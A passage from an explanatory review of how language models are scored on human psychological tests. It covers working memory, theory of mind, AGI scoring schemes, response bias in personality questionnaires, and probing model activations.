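| Word-list learning | Extra words recalled with each repetition | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| False memory | "Recognition" of unseen words related to the list, minus unrelated ones | 45.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Source memory | Accuracy on direct quotations, minus indirect ones | −7.8 points | −2.7 points |
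| False belief | Accuracy | 98.3% | 77.2% |
| Recursive mindreading | Change in accuracy per added level of belief | −1.7 points | −0.4 points |
| Confidence | AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | 0.714 | 0.573 |

The differences on the flanker and go/no-go tasks could be due to chance. The researchers chose these measures after seeing their first results, so the table is more useful for finding where models and people differ than for strictly testing whether they do.

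Several of the memory tasks don't measure memory when given to models, because the text stays in the prompt. In word-list learning, people hear 16 words five times. They recall about 7 after the first hearing and improve with repetition. The models, which could copy the list from the prompt, recalled 13.5 the first time and didn't improve. When repeating nine digits forwards, models were right 75% of the time and people 33%. When repeating only three digits backwards, models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. The three digits were still in the prompt, so the models' errors in reversing them can't come from limited memory in the usual sense.

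In the confidence task, test-takers answered two-option questions and rated how sure they were. The models were less accurate than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%). The models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.573 against 0.714 for people. For 47 of the 54 models, confidence ratings were less informative than the human average.

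The researchers then reran the 51 models that answer directly and looked at the probabilities the models gave to the two options. For the 41 models with enough usable answers, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.763, slightly above the human figure for stated confidence. The researchers chose the threshold for "enough" afterwards, but a wider set of 48 models still reached 0.705. A model's stated confidence can evidently leave out information the model has about whether its answer is right. Some researchers also look for such information in the model's internal activity.

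The thirteenth task asked models to classify strings of letters by an unfamiliar grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B got 86.7% of the classifications right but bet one sweet every time. In a control, the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, and only seven consistently followed the amount. For many of these models, the bets measured a preference for a label and were little evidence of caution or confidence.

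Nobody gave people the text versions of these tasks, so each gap between models and people may come partly from the change of format. The researchers also did not test closed commercial models, which include the strongest ones, or check whether published test materials were in the training data. Larger models were not consistently closer to people across the tasks. The results are therefore a poor basis for claims about language models in general, or about what a current leading model can do.

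### Whether the psychological groups apply to models

Psychologists group digit span, 2-back and operation span because all three are supposed to depend on working memory. If they also depend on it in language models, a model's scores on two of the tasks should help predict its score on the third.

To test this, the researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task. They first used only the main component of the scores on the other 12 tasks, a rough measure of how well a model does overall, and then added the family's results on the other tasks in the same group. The added results reduced the prediction error by 3%, with an interval from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. Of the 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

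The grouping didn't help because tasks in the same group were no more strongly correlated than tasks in different groups. Among the models, the average correlation was 0.02 lower within groups than between them. In a sample of 345 people who had done five of the tasks, it was 0.16 higher within groups. Digit span and 2-back correlated at 0.32 in those people but at 0.08 in the models, probably because the two tasks no longer both require holding something in mind when the digits and letters stay visible.

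A weak test can also miss a real grouping, so the researchers tried theirs on 100 simulated sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as they are in people. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the psychologists' grouping, so one that strong would probably have shown up in the real data. But the direct comparison was too imprecise to show that people and models differ, and 13 text tasks can't show that models have no working memory. Anyone who gives a model a percentile for "working memory" still needs evidence that the tasks used to calculate it belong together for models.

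### When the test hides the ability

Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say its name. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for requirements of a test, such as speaking, that are unrelated to the ability under study.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. To answer correctly, the model has to understand the question and reply with the right number, as well as know the grammar. Models generally did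 worse when asked. In the Pythia and OLMo families, accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although these models often gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability.

Hu and Frank found that the gap tended to be larger for smaller models on tests of grammar, predicting the last word of a passage, and completing patterns of digits. For the digit patterns, they compared writing the answer with choosing it from a list. Early in the training of one OLMo model, the less demanding tests also showed abilities that the more demanding ones did not. When an ability appears to "emerge" therefore depends partly on how the researcher tests for it.

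Making a test less demanding can also make it too generous. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people's first thought is $3. In the easier version, a model passed if it gave $1.50 a higher probability than $3. On problems of this type, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one but strongly preferred other, odd answers to both, so they could pass without being able to solve the problem. This was also the only area where model size had no statistically significant link to the gap between scores on the harder and easier versions. Choosing correctly between two options is reasonable evidence that a model has some relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model will write the answer, which is what someone who needs the answer has to know.

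Misunderstood instructions are another task demand, as in the 2-back task. Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did much worse as the task went from 1-back to 3-back, and concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024) tested this explanation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* by having models name the earlier letter, which shows which task they are doing, before saying whether it matched the current one.

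The weakest models were given instructions and a full worked example of 2-back, but they did 1-back instead and did it well, naming the letter one place back almost every time. One of them, Qwen 1.5 14B, never got two answers in a row right during ten practice rounds in which the researchers corrected its mistakes. If a person made such consistent errors, a psychologist would conclude that the person had misunderstood the task, and would not count the errors as evidence of a poor memory.

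Gemma 2 27B, whose scores were close to GPT-3.5's, started with the right task but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the 24 letters. It drifted further when Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, so its own mistakes probably contributed. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back and 57% in 10-back. Its 10-back score rose to 72% when it first worked through examples of the easier versions.

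Naming the letter also mattered because only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would have been right 67% of the time. Before the extra examples, Llama judged matches in 10-back with 72% accuracy, which was hardly better. Its ability to name the right letter out of the last ten was much stronger evidence that it was doing the task.

Hu and Lewis conclude that misunderstanding and drift at least partly explain the poor scores, and they don't rule out a memory limit as well. But the original claim about GPT-3.5 needed evidence that the model was doing 3-back when it failed, and the scores alone didn't provide it. *CogBattery* has the same weakness, since its models answered only "match" or "no match".

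### Whether theory-of-mind tests agree

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. The usual test is a false-belief story like the one about Sally, who doesn't know that Anne has moved her marble. Another false-belief test uses a container with unexpected contents, such as a chocolate box full of pencils, and the test-taker must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it holds. If both tests measure the same ability, scores on the two should be similar.

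In people, the evidence that theory of mind tests measure a single ability is mixed. *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* gave a diverse set of tests to preschoolers, older children and adults, and found minimal correlations at every age. The psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, quoted in the *evoprag 2022 handout* (2022), reports that scores on tests that ask children directly about false beliefs are highly correlated, while results from the indirect tests used with infants don't agree. Both findings can be right, because tests with the same underlying structure may measure one ability even if "theory of mind" as a whole is a name for several.

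*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) proposed checking whether such tests agree in language models too. There is some evidence that they may not. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that one model, GLM4, excelled at stories about unexpected contents but struggled with stories in which an object moves, so its score on either kind would have been a bad guide to its score on the other. This is only one older model, so the question remains open. Results can also vary within one test. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models got all 14 false-belief stories in *CogBattery* right, depending on how it presented them.

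Even if the tests agreed in people, they might measure something else in models, a problem that Trott (2026) calls "differential construct validity". Controls within a single test can help detect this. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. Each passage stops just before the location, for example with "Dave looks for the book in the", and the paper compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the old and new locations. Other versions end with "Dave thinks the book is in the".

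After the first stage of training, the best model, Olmo2 13B, did better than chance on false-belief passages with "thinks", but worse than chance on those with "looks for". The word "thinks" also pushed it towards the old location when Dave had seen the move. English speakers often say "he thinks" to hint that someone is wrong, so the cue carries some information, but a model that relies on it isn't keeping track of what Dave saw. Later training improved the results for "looks for".

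The researchers also asked where the character who had moved the object would look. That character always knows where the object is, so the right answer doesn't depend on whether the other character saw the move, but Olmo2 13B's answers did. This control shows that the model was partly mixing the characters up, although success on the false-belief passages alone would have suggested that it understood who knows what.

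Too few studies check for patterns in the test items that only a machine might exploit. *machine theory of mind needs machine validation* (2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that fewer than half had checked. None of the studies that checked found models outperforming people.

But controls can create their own task demands. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories, such as making a container transparent so the character could see inside. Models that had passed the original stories often failed the changed ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a later study found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what such changes implied. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the models missed facts such as the character being able to see through the container, and they could work out the character's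 beliefs once they had those facts.

### Whether a model has to succeed in the human way

Researchers can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether a model has a theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) traces much of the dispute to whether researchers ask if a model behaves as people do or if it performs the same kind of computation.

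Some models have done very well by the behavioural standard. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* used questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third person knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and outperformed them on questions with six levels. Supporters of this standard can argue that a calculator divides correctly without using the method children learn at school, and that it would be odd to hold language models to a stricter rule.

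The other side can answer that a calculator has been right on an enormous range of numbers, while a model has answered questions about a few hundred stories. Whether it will succeed on other stories depends on how it got those answers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) therefore agrees that a valid test must rule out simpler processes, such as matching keywords. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) adds that we expect a person to reason consistently across questions about the same situation, and that current models are known not to. A model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again and then fail to play paper, but most benchmarks test only the prediction.

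The human tests don't fully meet the stricter standard either. *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, a review of the classic tests, concludes that most of them don't require anyone to represent another person's mental state. If people can pass a test without theory of mind, there is no special reason to mark a model down for passing it in a different way.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) shows how hard the computational standard is to apply. The study, which worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, examined how models solve false-belief stories and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern of activity appeared when the story was about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no beliefs, and in tasks that used no natural language.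 Comparing what a character believes about an object's location with where it actually is seems a sensible way to solve the problem, and it is more than matching keywords. But someone who thinks theory of mind requires mechanisms specifically for beliefs could count the result against the model. The study leaves open whether the model also has such mechanisms.

To count as able to predict what someone with a false belief will do, a model has to keep succeeding when the names, wording, objects and sources of knowledge change, and when the character's belief is true. It doesn't have to work the way a person does. Whether it does matters more when someone uses the term "theory of mind" to claim something further, such as that the model will be tactful or will notice when a customer is confused. Experience with other people supports such expectations about a person, but a model needs a separate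 test for each one.

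## Scoring a model's cognitive profile against people

A cognitive profile shows how well a model does in each of several abilities, such as memory, reasoning and attention, usually in comparison with people. To build one, researchers group many tests by ability and combine the results within each group. They need the human comparison to interpret the results. If a model remembers 31 of 50 invented facts, for example, nobody can tell whether that is good without knowing how many an adult would remember.

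### DeepMind's three stages

Burnell and colleagues designed their protocol to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They list ten faculties and treat eight as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

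In the first stage, evaluators test the AI system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and the tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them. Evaluators keep the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real work requires knowledge and skills that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education.

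In the last stage, evaluators score each person and the system in every faculty, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed in each. If it does better than 40 of 1,000 adults on the learning tasks, it is at the 4th percentile for learning.

Here are the percentiles of two invented systems:

| Faculty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 70 | 74 |
| Generation | 95 | 80 |
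| Attention | 85 | 77 |
| Learning | 4 | 72 |
| Memory | 90 | 75 |
| Reasoning | 97 | 81 |
| Metacognition | 60 | 73 |
| Executive functions | 75 | 76 |
| Problem solving | 96 | 78 |
| Social cognition | 88 | 74 |
| **Average** | **76** | **76** |

System B does better than about three-quarters of adults in every faculty. System A has the same average but learns worse than 96% of adults. It might do well in a job it already has the knowledge for, but badly in one where it has to learn a firm's procedures on the job. This is plausible but unproven. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects real work.

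Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fail that standard. If people's scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties. A system's score at the 45th percentile in one faculty is therefore unremarkable, and a score at the 4th percentile is a much better reason for concern.

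Percentiles also need margins of error. In a sample of 200 people, only two score above the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues want the margins to reflect random variation between runs, the quality of the tasks, and doubts about whether the tasks isolate the intended faculty. Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty from random variation.

### What has been measured since

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with hypothetical systems, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system since then. Because suitable tests were scarce, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, with $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks. The competition covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in available tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social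 cognition.

One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games (described by its co-creator, zxsimon, in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*). In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes midway. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it started, and kept building. In the battle games, players must discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept rechecking the worse ones until about turn 13, when the game reversed the creatures' strengths.

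These examples help show how a model fails to change its plans, but they don't amount to a profile. Five people tried the battle games and found them easy, which shows that people can win, but a percentile based on five people could only move in steps of 20 points. zxsimon also thinks that a good evaluation should either closely match the real task or give stable results when the prompt and context change, and says that Turn Bench does neither.

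Human comparisons on other benchmarks are similarly limited. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This established that people can solve the puzzles without training, but it was too few people to show how a model ranks among adults. DeepMind's newer Kaggle benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, instead uses 544 prompts to test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026).

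### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real models in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they divide these abilities into ten categories derived from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its division into broad and narrow abilities grew out of a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. Freiesleben also takes this division as his starting point. Most major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

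The way the broad abilities change with age is further evidence that they differ. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems generally peaks and declines earlier than acquired knowledge does.

The AGI score gives each ability up to ten points and adds them up:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
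|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is divided into parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind, and one each for planning and adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full points for the rest.

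GPT-5's score of 57% is its share of the available points, not the percentage of people it outperformed. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This protects the score from saturation, since graders can switch to harder tests. But two graders may choose different tests or judge the same answer differently, so a difference of a few points between models would mean little unless the same people had graded both.

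Both results are now old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. By November, the best model scored 24 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so GPT-5's weaknesses in the table are a poor guide to those of current models.

### How weights and tests affect the total

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed without any AI model in mind, from the adapted tests and the weights, which came later. Nobody could have chosen the theory's abilities to make an AI model look good or bad, but the paper argues that the people who adapted the tests and set the weights should disclose their choices.

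A model's AGI score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count for 30% of the score, and GPT-5 got 29 of those 30 points. It got only 28 of the other 70, for a total of 57%. Its total would be 74% if those three subjects counted for 60% of the score, and 46% if they counted for 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

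Researchers who start from the same theory can choose very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws its domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but gives half the weight in its measure of generality to a single sensory and motor domain. A model that scored perfectly in every other domain and zero in that one would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body.

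Adding up the points also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, has the opposite problem, because a zero in any one ability makes the overall score zero. GPT-5, which has no points for memory storage, would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% overall while being unable to store new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

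The choice of tests can make one weakness count several times. Visual and auditory processing are together worth 20 points, and eight of the points for working memory also require images or sound. GPT-4 could process neither, so it could not have scored above 72% however well it reasoned.

The points are also coarse, so a model's progress adds nothing to its total until a grader decides that it deserves a point. GPT-5 got neither of the two points for visual reasoning. Yet Khoja, a co-author of the AGI score, and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark, where the older GPT-4o scored 43.8% and people averaged 88.9%.

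A model's score for memory storage depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero because it did not retain what it learned from one session to the next. They regard long prompts and search tools as workarounds that disguise the problem. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they deliberately ignore how its memory works. An assistant that saves notes and looks them up a week later could therefore do well on Burnell's memory tasks and still get no points for storage in Hendrycks's AGI score. Someone who wants an assistant to remember last week's instructions needs the result for the whole system, while a researcher studying whether the network itself can keep learning needs the stricter test.

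### The case for human norms and the case against

The strongest reason to use human norms is that people are a familiar reference. Most readers have some idea of what an average adult can remember or work out, but don't know what an ability of 4.3 on a rubric means. Human results also show whether a task is hard in general. If a model gets only 40% of the items right, the items may be nearly impossible, and a sample of people who get 35% would show that.

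Psychologists also know a good deal about what people's test scores predict. But, as with theory of mind, the same score from a model doesn't justify the same predictions. *CogBattery* found no sign that psychologists' groupings of tasks help predict models' scores.

A test that measures one ability in people may also measure a different one in a model. Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern, is a standard test of reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, and then did better than most people. Most adults see the shapes without difficulty, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning, but a model's score on the images may largely reflect how well it sees. In the text version, though, whoever describes the puzzle may do part of the reasoning for the model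 by picking out the features that matter.

The same model can rank differently depending on which people it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 adults take a test, and 700 of them have finished upper secondary school. A model outperforms 280 of those 700 and 240 of the other 300. It is better than most of the adults (52nd percentile) but worse than most of those who finished upper secondary school (40th percentile), which is the sample that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

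Human norms are least useful for comparing models that outscore everyone in the sample. Even if one such model solves twice as many hard mathematics problems as another, both will be at the top of the scale. Specialists would make a better comparison group, but they are harder to recruit, and the index that included groups of people already had too few human results to place some of those groups reliably.

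### Personality profiles and response bias

Researchers have also given models questionnaires about personality and attitudes to risk, and published the results as psychological profiles. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested whether such profiles reflect properties of the models or of the questionnaires. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk preference, including choices between lotteries, and compared the results with those from large samples of people.

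Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. In a test of neuroticism, a person who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both may simply have a habit of agreeing. Meyer and colleagues call such a habit a response bias. If $F$ is the average answer to items like the first and $R$ the average answer to items like the second, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, they estimate

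$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

A worrier who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire contained only items like "I worry about things", the two would look equally neurotic.

In a sample of 20,993 people, those who gave higher answers to one kind of item tended to give lower answers to the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

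The models clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, as one would expect if the content of the items had little effect on their answers. Traits could also vary little because developers train their models to have similar personalities, which would make bias look more important than it is. But that training should push the models towards the traits developers want, such as agreeableness, rather than towards the midpoint.

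Bias can also make a poor questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often check whether answers to different items on a scale agree, as they should if the items all measure one trait. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61 on scales whose items nearly all pointed the same way, but close to zero on balanced scales. Across all 29 scales and tasks, answers agreed less when a larger share of the items was reversed, with a correlation of −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

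The choice of items therefore changes the profile. When Meyer and colleagues scored the same model once with each kind of item, they often got quite different profiles. The ten commercial models had less bias than the open-weight ones (0.23 against 0.48 on their measure), but more than the average person (0.09). The comparison with the average person somewhat favours people, because averaging many individuals cancels out biases in opposite directions.

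These results are strong evidence against published personality profiles that used unbalanced questionnaires, but they don't show that models have no stable tendencies. Items such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model, and better tests might detect tendencies that these miss.

Ability tests are less vulnerable to this bias because their questions have right answers. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often, a model that always picks B scores 25%, the same as guessing. If B is correct 40% of the time, that model scores 40%, so ability tests need balanced answers just as personality scales need balanced items. The finding that bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation doesn't carry over to profiles of mathematics or reasoning, which Meyer and colleagues did not study.

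Metacognition scores are easier to misread than scores for other faculties, because many metacognition tests ask models to rate their own confidence. A model that always reports 80% confidence will look perfectly calibrated on a test where it gets 80% right and overconfident on a harder one. Evaluators can guard against this by checking, as *CogBattery* did, whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

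The choice of tasks can also distort an ability profile, even without response bias. Giving people the same tasks corrects for those that are hard for everyone, but not for those that are unusually hard for models. A model might be at the 76th percentile for learning if the lessons are in text and at the 30th if they are in video. Evaluators could check for this by building the profile twice, testing each faculty with different tasks the second time, and comparing the percentiles.

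## Evidence from a model's internal activity

Every measurement described so far is based on a model's outputs. Researchers who have a copy of the network can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These numbers can help show whether the model answered wrongly because it lacked information or because the last step of producing the answer failed.

### Reading activations with a probe

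Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's activation at the end of the prompt determines the score of each possible next token. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what it represents by looking at them.

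A probe learns to read one piece of information from these lists. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. She records the activations for many conclusions, labels each conclusion valid or invalid, and fits the formula

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. If an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 1 and the probability would be 73%. Training changes $w$ and $b$ but not the language model.

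A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples by chance, so researchers test it on examples it has not seen. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, trains its probes on 90% of a question set and tests them on the other 10%. A stricter test is to hold out a whole type of question, in case the probe has learned something specific to the types it was trained on.

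A probe can also miss information because the researcher looked in the wrong place. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four directions an agent would move in a grid, using activations from its written reasoning. For one model, a probe trained at random points in the reasoning was right 65.5% of the time at other random points, but 75.1% of the time at points where the activations leaned towards words about direction. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, unless the researcher has tried many layers and positions.

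A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. If a question mentions 44 cables, a probe may be able to read from the activations that 44 is even, although the model doesn't need that to answer how many cables there are.

To test whether internal activity causes a behaviour, researchers change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If a certain direction in the activations represents "valid", then adding it while the model processes an invalid conclusion should make the model more likely to accept the conclusion. Subtracting it should have the opposite effect, and adding a random direction of the same size should have neither effect. Changing activations in this way is called steering. A large enough change stops the model from working properly. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that most of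 their models produced unintelligible text if the steering continued while they wrote their answers.

### A model that always answered YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that a gap between a probe and a model's answers is easy to misread. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 600 sets of premises, each with one conclusion that followed and one that did not, usually because of one small edit such as a negation. The model was asked whether each conclusion followed and answered YES all 1,200 times. It scored 50% because half of the conclusions were valid.

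The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations for 29 of the 30 logical structures in the premises and conclusions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 and classified 90% of them correctly.

Villuri and colleagues found that the model's scores for the tokens YES and NO also helped distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, so this information was not hidden inside the model. They subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES to get a margin. The model answers YES whenever this margin is above zero. The margins ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, without any probe, but the model answered YES every time because all the margins were above zero.

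A better threshold puts most of these answers right. The researchers chose one on 29 structures at a time, and it came to about 2.93. Four invented margins show what it does:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold at 0 | Answer with threshold at 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 2.1 | YES | NO |

The real margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The new threshold raised accuracy on the held-out structures from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

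Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, for much the same reason. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and left the order of the margins largely unchanged. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, which suggests that reasoning adds something beyond a better threshold.

The position of the threshold also explained most of the effect of wording. The researchers gave each of five models 18 versions of the prompt that used ordinary words as answers. Across these 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. How well the margins ranked the conclusions changed much less than accuracy did. A small model's score on yes-or-no questions may therefore depend more on the prompt's wording than on how well the model can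 tell the two kinds of item apart.

The larger models' problem was instead that some of their responses contained neither YES nor NO. This happened in 113 of an 8-billion-parameter version's 1,200 responses, so it scored 85%, worse than the 93% of a version half its size. With a fitted threshold on its margins, it got 94% right, slightly more than the smaller model.

### Three explanations for a failure

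When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can separate three explanations:

| Explanation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Information the output doesn't use | Near 0.5 | High | Reading or changing the internal activity |
| No information found | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

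Qwen3-0.6B mostly had a misplaced threshold. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.08, so the model's activations contained some information that its output didn't use, but the gap shrank to 0.01 in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge in their experiment was already in the output scores.

Whether the small model "can" recognise valid conclusions depends on which of these explanations is right. Harding and Sharadin treat the software's method of picking a token from the scores as a background condition, not as part of the model. Moving the threshold changes only that condition, so the 81% is a result of the model itself. If the margin had been uninformative and only a probe could separate the conclusions, the success would be a result of the model and the probe together. An evaluator could then report that the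 activations contained the information, but not that the model could do the task.

Villuri and colleagues found one kind of failure that the table leaves out. When they replaced YES and NO with the letters B and A, the margins of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The margins ranked the answers almost completely backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct. The model evidently separated the conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each group. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, choosing an option and then connecting it to a symbol, and here the second stage seems to have failed.

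The probe's 0.96 is also weaker evidence of logic than it looks, because a probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which tend to sound less plausible whatever the premises are. The best evidence of inference comes from conclusions that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence. The probe reached 0.92 on these with the premises, but only 0.59 without them.

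A maze task removed this clue. An ant starts at a known point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to determine whether a stated end position is right. Each wrong position was the correct answer to another maze, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. The model again answered YES every time. On mazes of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no signal to find. On mazes of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This effect is much smaller than in the logic task, but a plausible-sounding answer can't explain it.

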